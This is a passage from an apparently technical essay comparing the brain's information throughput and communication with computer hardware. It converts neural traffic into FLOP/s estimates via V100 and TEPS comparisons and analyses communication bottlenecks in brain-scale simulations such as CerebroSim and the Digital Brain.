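Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and the holder of a recent record studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second.

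Some of their other figures are higher, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They note that the speech figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. A factor of five hardly matters to their argument, though, because they compare behaviour with the gigabit or so per second that the cones in one eye can supply. They call the ratio, about 10⁸, the "sifting number". Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* quotes Meister as saying that the senses take in a trillion bits per second, a thousand times the paper's figure.

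The main published objection is that the tasks leave out unconscious processes. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski wrote a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), cited in Cook's *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026). Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, considered the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

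If a walker adjusts 100 muscles ten times a second, each to one of four levels, that would be up to 2,000 bits per second, though the true figure would be lower because muscles work together. Zheng and Meister's method would count only the choices that affect the task, such as which way to turn. Their reply to an objection about unconscious processing is about learning. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes need to absorb only about 2 bits to adapt to the new range of angles. That calculation doesn't address how much information the nervous system uses to keep a body upright.

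Jiang accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but interprets it as the rate of high-level choices. A person solving a Rubik's cube may decide on only a few turns per second, while the hands, spinal cord and cerebellum handle grip, force and correction for each one. Jiang considers it still an empirical question whether there is also a faster stream of plans or thoughts that never reaches behaviour.

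Even if 10 bits per second is right for everything a person does, it is a poor guide to the traffic inside the brain. Zheng and Meister calculated that a fly's steering in response to a turning scene conveyed 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what the single neuron H1 conveys about such motion. The measurement covers only one dimension of flight, but the neuron still carries more information than the behaviour it helps to guide. They also cite AlexNet, an image-recognition program that uses 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce an image of 1.2 million bits to a choice among 1,000 categories, or 10 bits. The output is small because the program discards nearly all the information in the image, and it needs all those neurons to determine what to discard.

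Computers routinely have ratios of internal traffic to output this large. The 120-billion-parameter language model described earlier reads 240 gigabytes to produce each token. If it chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each choice conveys at most 17 bits, so the model moves about 10¹¹ bits for every bit it writes. The brain's source traffic of 8.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second is just under 10¹¹ times its behavioural output of 10 bits per second. The close match is a coincidence, but in both cases the output rate is a poor guide to the internal traffic.

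Zheng and Meister don't make that mistake either. They estimate that one cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and they treat this as a problem to explain. They suggest that an "outer brain" handles sensation and movement at high rates while an "inner brain" makes decisions using very little data. If the inner brain's internal traffic were really that low, totals based on counting every neuron would include a lot of redundancy. But they find little evidence of duplicate neurons, and they suspect that the inner brain looks simple partly because experimenters give animals simple tasks. A monkey that chooses between two directions can't reveal more than one bit per choice, however much information its neurons exchange.

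## Converting communication into operations per second

Comparing the brain's communication with the usual estimates of its computing power requires converting the communication into FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports two methods. One compares the brain with a single V100 chip and suggests about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The other starts from the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) and gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both assume that brains and computers balance communication and computation in roughly the same way.

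### Christiano's argument

The reasoning that Christiano gives in Open Philanthropy's notes has three steps:

1. Evolution had to divide limited energy and space between communication and computation. Engineers have to divide a chip's energy and area between the same two things.
2. Each is worth more when there is plenty of the other, so a roughly even split is sensible in a wide range of cases.
3. If a brain and a computer strike a similar balance and have similar communication, they probably have similar computation too.

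Christiano also puts some weight on a simpler argument that doesn't depend on resources. If two computers are comparable on one dimension and nobody can measure the others, the median guess should be that they are comparable on those as well. Carlsmith's analogy is two bakers whose cheesecake crusts are about equally good. The best guess is that their fillings are too, because the same skill went into both. Carlsmith notes that the argument looks different if all one knows about two computers is that both are green.

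### A simple production function

A production function gives the performance a designer gets from each combination of resources. Christiano would start from something like logarithmic returns, where each doubling of communication or computation adds the same amount. Designs then rank in the same order as they would by the earlier formula for a brain's performance, with *a* set to 1/2:

performance = √(C × M),

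where C is the number of bytes moved per second and M the number of operations per second. If a share *s* of the energy goes to communication and the rest to computation, performance is proportional to √(s(1 − s)). It is highest at an even split, but the peak is broad. A 75–25 split lowers performance by only 13%, and a 90–10 split lowers it by 40%.

An even split is also fairly safe when the designer doesn't know the production function, because it always provides at least half as much communication and half as much computation as any other split. In the earlier example, the brain needs one unit of communication for every unit of computation, and a unit of communication takes 35 times as much energy. The best split gives 97% of the energy to communication and 3% to computation, but an even split still achieves 51% of the maximum.

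But a designer who knew those figures would choose a 97–3 split. Christiano's second step shows that an even split is rarely a bad choice, but not that evolution chose one. The energy budgets described earlier suggest that grey matter uses perhaps two to five times as much energy on communication as on computation, or 35 times as much by Levy and Calvert's estimate.

The bigger problem is that an even split of energy doesn't determine how many operations the energy pays for. From the definitions above,

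M / C = ((1 − s) / s) × (energy per byte / energy per operation).

The table compares two machines that each have 10,000 units of energy and split it evenly.

| | Energy per byte | Energy per operation | Bytes | Operations | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 100 | 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Machine B | 100 | 0.01 | 50 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

Someone who measured only communication would judge the machines equal, although B performs 100 times as many operations. Christiano's argument therefore also depends on the premise that the ratio of the energy needed to move a byte to the energy needed for an operation is about the same in brains as in chips. Checking that premise would require knowing what an operation in the brain is, which is the question that communication estimates are meant to avoid.

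The argument can still rule out extreme figures. Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that the brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ FLOP/s with the traffic Christiano estimates. Evolution would then seem to have allocated resources poorly, because moving some from computation to communication would have improved the brain.

On a rough calculation from Lennie's energy budget, a spike takes 2.4 billion ATP molecules, so at 10 bits per spike, a byte takes about 2 billion. With traffic of 10¹¹ bytes per second, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would mean a billion operations per byte, and an even split of energy would leave about 2 ATP for each operation. Christiano is very willing to bet that the equivalent of a FLOP takes at least 10. But 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would leave about 2,000 ATP per operation, which is hard to rule out.

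### The comparison with a V100

Christiano compares two of the V100's bandwidths with his estimates of the brain's traffic, and Carlsmith adds comparisons of memory and power. The last column shows what the brain's computing speed would be if it differed from the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by the same factor as the quantity in that row.

| | V100 | Brain | Brain as a multiple of the V100 | Implied FLOP/s |
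|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication | 10¹² bytes/s | 10¹¹ bytes/s | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10¹¹ bytes/s | 10⁹ bytes/s | 0.003 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory | 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ bytes | 3,000–30,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷–3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Power | 300 W | 20 W | 0.07 | 7 × 10¹² |

Carlsmith reasons that the brain's communication is comparable to the V100's or worse, so its computation may be too. This gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, without scaling the speed in proportion to communication. But he points out that if each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory would take a cluster of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which would raise the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s accordingly.

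The table is a problem for the bakers' analogy because the brain has a three-hundredth of the V100's long-distance communication but thousands of times its memory. If the ratios for communication and memory differ this much, a match on one of them is weak evidence about computation.

Christiano chose which bandwidths to compare by matching memory. A V100 should hold about as much as the synapses within reach of a neuron's short-distance connections, and a cluster of V100s about as much as those within reach of its long-distance connections. The match for a single chip is close, since ten million neurons with 2,100 to 3,700 synapses each, at 5 bits per synapse, store 13 to 23 gigabytes, and a V100 holds about 30. But this matches the chip to one patch of cortex, while the 10¹¹ bytes per second is the traffic of all 86 billion neurons.

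The long-distance row probably overstates the V100's advantage over the brain. It uses 3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, the speed of the V100's links to other GPUs in the same server. The chip's network connection is closer to a link across the whole brain, and it carries only about 6 × 10⁹ bytes per second by the hardware figures given earlier. That is six times the brain's long-distance traffic instead of 300 times, and it implies about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain, close to the short-distance figure.

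### From TEPS to FLOP/s

The other conversion uses the measured scores of eight top supercomputers. AI Impacts found that they scored about 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. The median of 1.9 billion and the mean of 1.7 billion correspond to about 530 and 590 FLOP/s per TEPS, which Carlsmith rounds to 500–600. Multiplying by the brain's 18 to 640 trillion TEPS gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

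The eight machines differ by only about a factor of two, while the brain's TEPS range spans a factor of 36. On these figures, almost all the uncertainty seems to be about the brain.

Carlsmith's main doubt about this conversion is whether the brain has many more relevant edges than synapses, or more nodes than neurons. If so, the implied FLOP/s would be higher.

### Why the two conversions disagree

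The conversions give very different answers mainly because the V100 comparison uses source traffic and the TEPS conversion uses delivered traffic. Suppose every neuron fires once a second and each spike carries 10 bits:

| | V100 comparison | TEPS conversion |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's communication | 1.1 × 10¹¹ bytes/s | 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ traversals/s |
| Operations per unit of communication | 100 | 550 |
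| Implied FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.0–1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The TEPS result is 9,000 to 16,000 times as high. Most of the difference comes from fan-out, which produces 1,700 to 3,000 traversals for every byte of source traffic. The remaining factor of 5.5 comes from the machines' ratios. The published results are closer together because Carlsmith uses the V100's full speed as an upper limit instead of scaling it down, and because the TEPS range includes firing rates as low as 0.1 spikes per second.

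The V100 comparison nearly agrees with the TEPS conversion if it uses delivered traffic instead. At this firing rate, the brain delivers 225 to 400 trillion bytes per second, which equals the memory bandwidth of 225 to 400 V100s. Together those chips perform 2.3 to 4.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is inside the range from the TEPS conversion.

Delivered traffic, which counts a spike once for every synapse it reaches, seems the better match for memory bandwidth, because a simulation has to read a separate strength from memory for each synapse. On that count, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s looks too low. There is also a case for counting each spike only once, since a GPU's memory traffic doesn't include reuse of numbers it has already fetched.

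### The TEPS conversion on newer machines

Fugaku scores 442 petaflop/s on Linpack, the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking, and 204,068 billion TEPS on Graph500's June 2025 list. That is about 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS, four times AI Impacts' ratio. At Fugaku's ratio, the brain's range becomes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

For the H100 cluster that holds the Graph500 record, the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Eagle, a Microsoft supercomputer also built from H100s, offers a basis for estimating the cluster's 64-bit speed. TOP500 lists Eagle at 561.2 petaflop/s, and its core count implies 14,400 GPUs, or about 39 teraflop/s each. At that rate the record cluster's 8,192 GPUs would reach 320 petaflop/s, or 780 FLOP/s per TEPS. In 16-bit arithmetic an H100's peak is 990 teraflop/s, about 25 times as fast, which raises the ratio to 20,000.

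The table adds two American supercomputers, Aurora and Frontier. All but the first two rows use either Linpack scores, which are based on 64-bit arithmetic, or H100 speeds.

| Machine and measure of speed | FLOP/s per TEPS | Brain's implied FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, HPCG | 78 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵–5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| AI Impacts' eight supercomputers | 500–600 | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 cluster, 64-bit | 780 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶–5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
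| Fugaku, Linpack | 2,200 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶–1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Aurora, Linpack | 15,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷–9.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 cluster, 16-bit | 20,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷–1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Frontier, Linpack | 46,000 | 8.2 × 10¹⁷–2.9 × 10¹⁹ |

These speeds are current. The ten leading supercomputers did not change between June and November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026).

Even among the 64-bit results for Linpack and the H100 cluster, the ratio now varies about 60-fold, more than the brain's own TEPS range.

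It isn't obvious which precision suits the brain. AI Impacts based its ratio on the kind of supercomputer scores that use 64-bit arithmetic, but an estimate of 5 bits per synapse doesn't suggest that the brain needs such accuracy. Using 16-bit arithmetic seems more natural and raises the estimate 25-fold. The estimate in the 16-bit row is a little too high, however, because it uses the chip's advertised peak.

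Scores on HPCG, the sparse benchmark described earlier, depend mostly on how fast a machine moves data. Dividing them by TEPS therefore largely compares one measure of communication with another, and gives little information about how much arithmetic the brain does, even though neurons are also sparsely connected. Using HPCG instead of Linpack does bring some of the machines closer together. Fugaku has 78 HPCG operations per edge and Aurora has 81, although their Linpack ratios differ almost sevenfold. Frontier is still an outlier at about 470.

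### Better software lowers the brain's estimate

Some of the variation in these ratios comes from software. According to RIKEN, Fugaku's first Graph500 entry with all its computing units scored 102,955 billion TEPS in November 2020. Programmers then found a faster way to search a graph, and the score rose to 137,096 billion by June 2023 and 204,068 billion in 2025. Fugaku's computing speed stayed at 442 petaflop/s, so the ratio fell from 4,300 to 3,200 and then to 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS. This lowered the top of the brain's implied range from 2.7 × 10¹⁸ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

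The effect is even larger for three entries that used H100s. The table assumes the same 64-bit speed for each GPU and eight GPUs in every server.

| Entry | Servers | Billion TEPS per server | FLOP/s per TEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's EOS, June 2025 list | 416 | 94 | 3,300 |
| Record cluster, June 2025 list | 512 | 248 | 1,300 |
| Record cluster, November 2025 list | 1,024 | 400 | 780 |

The ratio fell fourfold although the chips were the same. The entries searched graphs of different sizes and may have had different networks, but software is probably the main reason. Poor use of the hardware may also explain why Frontier and Aurora have such high ratios. Graph500 lists their software as derived from that of Fugaku, which has no GPUs, so the software may have left much of the two machines' arithmetic hardware idle.

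The record cluster's score also includes edges that its program almost certainly skipped. If the cluster followed only 80 trillion edges per second, as estimated earlier from its network bandwidth, the ratio would be 4,000 FLOP/s per edge in 64-bit arithmetic and about 100,000 in 16-bit. The highest estimate for the brain would then be 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

### Changing the chip changes the estimate

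The V100 comparison has the same weakness. The table multiplies Christiano's 10¹¹ bytes per second by the number of operations various processors can perform per byte of memory bandwidth.

| Processor and number format | Brain's implied FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Older AMD processor from the *Roofline* study, 64-bit | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Newer AMD processor from the same study, 64-bit | 4.4 × 10¹¹ |
| LineShine's processor, 64-bit | 1.5 × 10¹² |
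| V100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| H100, 16-bit | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The estimates span a factor of 1,500, although the brain's traffic is the same in every row. In 2009, when Williams and his colleagues published *Roofline*, this method would have given an estimate for the older AMD processor one-thousandth of the one Rubin's 4-bit speed gives today. Part of the rise comes from counting easier operations, since a 4-bit multiplication needs far less circuitry than a 64-bit one. But the V100's 16-bit figure is nine times that of LineShine, a 2026 machine, so a processor's purpose matters as well as its age.

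Christiano himself says in Open Philanthropy's notes that traditional processors performed less computation per unit of communication than GPUs, and that applying their ratio to the brain would give very low estimates. He attributes the older ratio partly to convenience, because software is easier to write when a program can use anything in memory and the programmer doesn't have to plan data movement or parallel work. That would make older processors a poor guide to the brain, since evolution didn't have to make programming easy.

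He adds that current supercomputers use comparable amounts of energy for computation and for communication, including communication within chips. If so, their designs are close to the even split in his argument, and their ratios deserve more weight. But the *Roofline* and LineShine figures count only the traffic between a processor and its main memory. Moving data inside the chip also uses energy, so the ratio of operations to memory traffic could change severalfold while the overall energy split stayed the same.

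The V100, the H100 and Rubin all perform about 20,000 16-bit operations for each byte that their network connections can carry. Multiplying this ratio by the brain's long-distance traffic of 10⁹ bytes per second gives 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for all three. This agrees well with their short-distance estimates, but all three were designed for similar AI work, so the agreement doesn't show that the ratio applies to a brain.

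### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith lists changing ratios as one of three general problems. Another is that the best balance between communication and computation varies by task. Chip designers choose ratios for the programs they expect customers to run, and a GPU's high ratio suits programs that use each number many times. A brain handles a single stream of activity, as did the language model that used only about 0.5% of a Rubin's arithmetic capacity. Anyone who multiplies the brain's traffic by a GPU's peak ratio may therefore attribute to the brain arithmetic that the GPU couldn't use on a similar task.

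He also points out that evolution and engineers face different constraints. In the production function above, such differences change the resources a byte requires relative to an operation, but nobody knows by how much or in which direction.

Despite these reservations, Carlsmith thinks that similar approaches could be useful with more work.

### Making up for less computation

One objection is that the brain, like Machine B, might have access to operations that use very few resources. Christiano replies that a computer might still match the brain's overall performance without matching its computation, because extra communication makes each operation more valuable.

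If performance equals √(C × M), a machine with ten times the brain's communication can match the brain with a tenth of the computation. By Christiano's figures, the V100 has ten times the brain's short-distance communication, so its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would match a brain that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It has 300 times the brain's long-distance communication, and by that measure it would match a brain that performed 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

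This depends on how easily one resource can replace the other. Most real tasks probably fall somewhere between the two imaginary brains described earlier. For example, a program can sometimes look up a stored result instead of recalculating it, but it can't replace all its arithmetic this way.

The reply also depends on source traffic being the right measure. If delivered traffic is the right measure, a V100 has only 1/400 to 1/225 of the brain's short-distance communication and would need more computation than the brain to compensate. A group of 12 to 21 Rubins would have enough memory bandwidth to match the delivered traffic at 1 spike per second. They would perform 5 to 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but could store only about a thirtieth of the brain's synapses at 5 bits each.

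Storing every synapse would take 380 to 690 Rubins, with a combined speed of 1.5 to 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The extra speed comes with the memory and is not evidence of how much arithmetic the brain does. A designer trying to minimize cost would probably choose chips with more memory and less arithmetic, and the same method would then give a lower figure for the brain.

Christiano considers communication estimates useful even if they can't be converted to FLOP/s. He thinks they are plausibly more robust than estimates of computation and give a separate way to compare the brain's power with that of computers. On that view, a higher operation count wouldn't invalidate the evidence from communication, and someone judging whether a machine could rival a brain should consider both measures.

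## What brain simulations on supercomputers show

Two research groups in China have simulated networks of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Their measurements are a test of whether communication limits a machine that does brain-like work. In both simulations the processors used less than 2% of their arithmetic capacity. Much of the rest went unused because of the time spent moving data, but the bottleneck was often between a processor and its own memory rather than in the network connecting the processors.

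### The simulation cycle

Most large simulations use point neurons, which have a single voltage and no branches. Between incoming spikes, the voltage drifts back towards its resting level. The program divides simulated time into steps, usually of 0.1 or 1 millisecond, and repeats a cycle:

1. Each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and notes which of them fire.
2. The processors exchange spikes, by sending the identities of the neurons that fired to the processors that hold their targets.
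3. Each processor delivers the spikes it has received. It looks up the sender's synapses in memory and adds the strength of each one to the input of the target neuron.

The exchange uses the network, while delivery mostly uses memory. For each synapse, the processor does little more than one addition, but it has to fetch the synapse's strength and then update the input of a neuron stored elsewhere. The slowdown factor is the total computing time, in seconds, for each second of simulated activity. At a factor of 1, the simulation runs in real time.

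Processors also have to wait for one another. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, point out that a neuron can't move on to the next period until its processor has confirmed that every spike from the previous period has arrived. A processor that has received nothing still has to check whether no neuron fired or a message is late.

### A two-processor example

Processor P simulates neuron A, and processor Q simulates neuron B. A spike from A takes 1.5 milliseconds to affect B, and a spike from B takes 3 milliseconds to affect A. Each simulation step is 0.1 milliseconds long.

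Suppose neuron A fires at 0.2 milliseconds and its spike is due at neuron B, which processor Q simulates, at 1.7 milliseconds. If the processors exchange spikes every 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time, Q receives the spike when it has simulated B up to 1.5 milliseconds, and can add it at the right moment. If they exchange spikes every 2 milliseconds, Q has already simulated B past 1.7 milliseconds without the spike, so its results for B may be wrong. The longest safe interval is therefore the shortest delay between neurons on different processors.

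Now suppose a processor needs 30 microseconds to compute a step and an exchange takes 50 microseconds.

| | Exchanges per simulated second | Computing (s) | Exchanging (s) | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every 0.1 ms | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Exchange every 1.5 ms | 667 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Exchange every 1.5 ms, but Q needs 60 μs per step | 667 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

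If Q has more work than P, as in the last row, P is idle almost half the time. More bandwidth wouldn't help in any of these cases, because each exchange contains only a few bytes. The delays come from latency and from synchronisation, in which processors wait for each other to stay in step.

Simulators can reduce both. MONET, a Japanese simulator, exchanges spikes at intervals of half the shortest delay. In the example, spikes fired in the first 0.75 milliseconds could travel while the processors computed the next 0.75, and still arrive on time.

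Feng, Zeng and colleagues let processors run without waiting for one another at every step, synchronising them only once every several steps. If a spike arrives late, the receiving processor returns the affected neuron to its earlier state and recalculates. If the neuron had wrongly fired, the processor sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the error. Together with faster messaging, this made a model of the marmoset brain run up to 1.4 times as fast as on an existing simulator, using up to 174 nodes. If the amount of computing didn't fall, the existing simulator must have spent at least 29% of its time on communication and waiting.

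### CerebroSim's small messages

The largest of these simulations by number of synapses, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. Each node ran 16 processes, or separate copies of the program, and each process held about 290,000 neurons and 340 million synapses. The team used brain scans to set how many neurons each region had and how strongly the regions were connected.

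The simulation sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, which is 1.1% of the combined peak of the nodes it used (about 2,220 petaflop/s). LineShine reaches a similar share of its peak, 0.8%, on HPCG, a sparse benchmark in which memory bandwidth limits performance.

When a process broadcast its spikes to other processes, the average message was 357 bytes long. Network links approach full speed only with packets of roughly 4 to 8 kilobytes. Feng, Lyu and colleagues divide 357 bytes by 8 kilobytes to estimate that such messages would use only about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth. Dividing by 4 kilobytes instead gives 8.7%. They did not measure how busy LineShine's links were.

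The number of messages is a bigger problem than the number of bytes. A process had 18,984 partners on average, so if each process sent every partner one message of average size per step, a node would send about 304,000 messages totaling 108 megabytes. The node's 1.6-terabit connection could carry that much data in 0.54 milliseconds. At LineShine's latency of 1.07 microseconds per hop, sending the messages one after another would take 325 milliseconds, 600 times as long. Real nodes have many messages in transit at once, but they would need hundreds in transit before bandwidth became the limit.

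### Delay-aware broadcast

CerebroSim therefore sends each message in several hops through a virtual grid of processes, and at each stop it combines all the messages that have the same next hop. The best results came from three-dimensional grids in which a process can send directly to any other on the same line. With 294,912 processes, such a grid would have about 67 processes along each side, so each process would send directly to about 200 others instead of 19,000.

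CerebroSim also makes use of the differences in delay between synapses. The shortest delay between processes is one step, which in a conventional simulator would force every process to do a full exchange at every step. But the average delay is 76 steps. CerebroSim sends urgent spikes first, then uses spare network capacity to send others early. The receiving process keeps an early spike until it is due, so the results don't change. If too many early messages are still in transit, the program stops adding more, to leave room for urgent ones.

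This made the whole application 59 to 262% faster than it was with the standard method. The standard method must therefore have spent at least 37 to 72% of its time on work that the new one avoided or overlapped with computation. Part of that work was filtering, because the standard method sends every spike to every process, and each process then has to discard the ones it doesn't need.

After these changes, the network was no longer the main limit. As the number of nodes rose from 144 to 18,432, with the same amount of simulation per node, computing took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, while efficiency in the main phase fell to 91%. At full scale, the processes must have spent at least 220 of about 3,150 seconds, or 7%, waiting for communication.

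Spreading a fixed network over more nodes was harder. The whole-brain simulation ran 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes, but doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the half-brain simulation only about 1.5 times as fast, because each node had too little computation left to hide the communication time. Efficiency also depended on the number of nodes, even when the work per node was the same. It was 90% for a quarter of a brain on 9,216 nodes and 71% for half a brain on 18,432.

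### Memory in CerebroSim

Memory is the main limit on how fast spikes can be delivered, according to Feng, Lyu and colleagues. They sped up delivery by moving the synapses and their index into each node's fast memory and by fetching data shortly before the processor needed it. Fetching further ahead slowed delivery, because so few synapses are active in any step that most of the extra data was useless.

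The roofline model gives a rough check on whether memory bandwidth limited performance. Each node performed about 1.3 teraflop/s and can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fast memory. If a node used all of that bandwidth, it performed 0.17 operations per byte, which matches the low end of the range for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. Delivering spikes is a similar task, so memory bandwidth alone could explain why the nodes used so little of their arithmetic capacity. Without a measurement of the actual memory traffic, this is only a consistency check.

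Memory capacity is a separate constraint. The whole-brain simulation needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, which would take up 5 to 9 petabytes at 27 bytes each. Dongarra puts LineShine's total memory at roughly 13 petabytes.

CerebroSim can also avoid storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program feeds numbers such as the neuron's identity into a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same list of targets, strengths and delays every time. The program can discard the list after delivering the spike and recreate it for the next one. In tests on 144 nodes, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating synapses reduced it to 22%. But this only works if synapses are fixed and follow a statistical rule, because the generator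 can't reproduce strengths that have changed through learning.

### How fast CerebroSim runs

Feng, Lyu and colleagues don't report the firing rate, the length of simulated time or the slowdown factor, but the firing rate can be estimated from the size of the messages. If each message contains one process's spikes from one step, and each spike takes up 4 bytes, then about 89 of the process's 290,000 neurons fire in each step. If a step is 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron fires about 3 times per second on average. That step length is plausible because it makes the average delay 7.6 milliseconds and the longest 35. With 1-millisecond steps, some spikes would take a third of a second to arrive.

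At 3 spikes per second each, 100 trillion synapses would receive 3 × 10¹⁴ spikes per simulated second, which is within AI Impacts' range for the brain. The number of spikes the computer handled per second of real time depends on how much slower than real time the simulation ran, which is unknown. If the main phase covered 100 simulated seconds, the computer handled about 10 trillion spikes per second of real time.

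### The Digital Brain's 65-fold slowdown

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports slowdown factors. Its Digital Brain has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs. The model has no synaptic delays, and the GPUs exchange spikes every millisecond. The table compares it with two earlier simulations listed in *Digital Twin Brain*, an earlier paper on the same platform. A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse, the equivalent of a traversed edge.

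| Simulation | Synapses (trillions) | Spikes per second | Slowdown factor | Synaptic events per second of computing (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, on IBM's Blue Gene/Q | 16 | 8.1 | 388 | 0.33 |
| MONET, on Japan's K computer | 24.5 | 4 | 322 | 0.30 |
| Digital Brain | 47.8 | 7 | 65 | 5.1 |
| Digital Brain | 47.8 | 15 | 78.8 | 9.1 |
| Digital Brain | 47.8 | 30 | 118.8 | 12.1 |

The highest rate, 12 trillion events per second, is about two-thirds of the low end of AI Impacts' range for the brain. The true rate may be half as high, because Lu and colleagues may have counted each connection twice, once for each of the two kinds of receptor it acts through. They give neurons in the cortex and subcortex 1,000 inputs each and those in the brainstem and cerebellum 100 each, which adds up to only 23.9 trillion connections.

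When the number of spikes rose 4.3-fold, the running time rose only 1.8-fold. Extending this trend down to a firing rate of zero leaves about 40 to 50 of the 65 seconds of computing per simulated second. Most of the running time therefore depends little on the number of spikes, and lowering the firing rate to a realistic 0.3 or 1 per second would save relatively little.

Some of that fixed time goes to updating neurons, which the program does whether or not they fire. The cycle for one simulated millisecond takes 65 milliseconds. A GPU in this cluster could read its entire memory in 16 milliseconds, or about four times per cycle. Waiting also lengthens the cycle, because every GPU has to finish before any can start the next one. In one test, the slowest GPU took between 1.14 and 1.59 times as long as the average, depending on the firing rate.

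### Routing and memory in the Digital Brain

*Digital Twin Brain* reports low use of every resource except memory space. Each GPU has a theoretical speed of about 9 teraflop/s. The busiest part of the calculation reached 0.15 teraflop/s, or 1.7% of that speed, and adding up incoming spikes reached less than 0.1%. Traffic between nodes was 0.8 gigabytes per second at a firing rate of 7 spikes per second, and 1.4 gigabytes per second at a rate of 30. If these figures are for one GPU, and four GPUs share a node's connection equally, they amount to 13% and 22% of the available bandwidth. The paper attributes the low use to sparse spiking, which scatters memory accesses that a GPU would otherwise combine.

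One experiment isolated the effect of the brain's wiring. The researchers kept the firing rate and the numbers of neurons, synapses and GPUs the same, but connected each small region to only two neighbours. This simulation ran much faster than one with brain-like connections. Both had the same number of spikes to deliver, but each GPU in the faster simulation exchanged them with fewer other GPUs, so the speedup is good evidence that communication was slowing down the realistic version.

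Lu and colleagues placed strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half. They also divided the GPUs into groups. A GPU sends messages for another group to a "bridge" GPU, which passes them on. This reduces the number of messages to roughly its square root. In a machine with 14,012 GPUs, each would exchange messages directly with roughly one or two hundred others instead of thousands.

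Memory capacity limited the model's size. Each GPU has 16 gigabytes for an average of 3.4 billion synapses, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. Lu and colleagues say they couldn't reach biological scale because of limits on both communication and memory bandwidth. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on this work, estimates that the model has roughly a tenth as many synapses as the brain. The figure is 15 to 27% by AI Impacts' lower count of the brain's synapses.

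### Detailed neurons on Fugaku

A simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has far fewer neurons but models each one in much more detail. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the simulation represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments.

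Feng, Lyu and colleagues report that the simulation used 145,728 nodes and reached an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s. Dongarra gives each node a peak of 3.4 teraflop/s, so the simulation reached about 1.5% of the nodes' combined peak. That is close to CerebroSim's share, but the two shares can't have the same explanation.

Each node held only about 60 neurons. If every neuron fired once per second, the whole cortex would produce 9 million spikes per simulated second. Identifying the sender of each spike takes 3 bytes, so even a node that received every spike would receive only 27 megabytes per simulated second. Memory wasn't a problem either, since the machine had over 100 kilobytes for each synapse.

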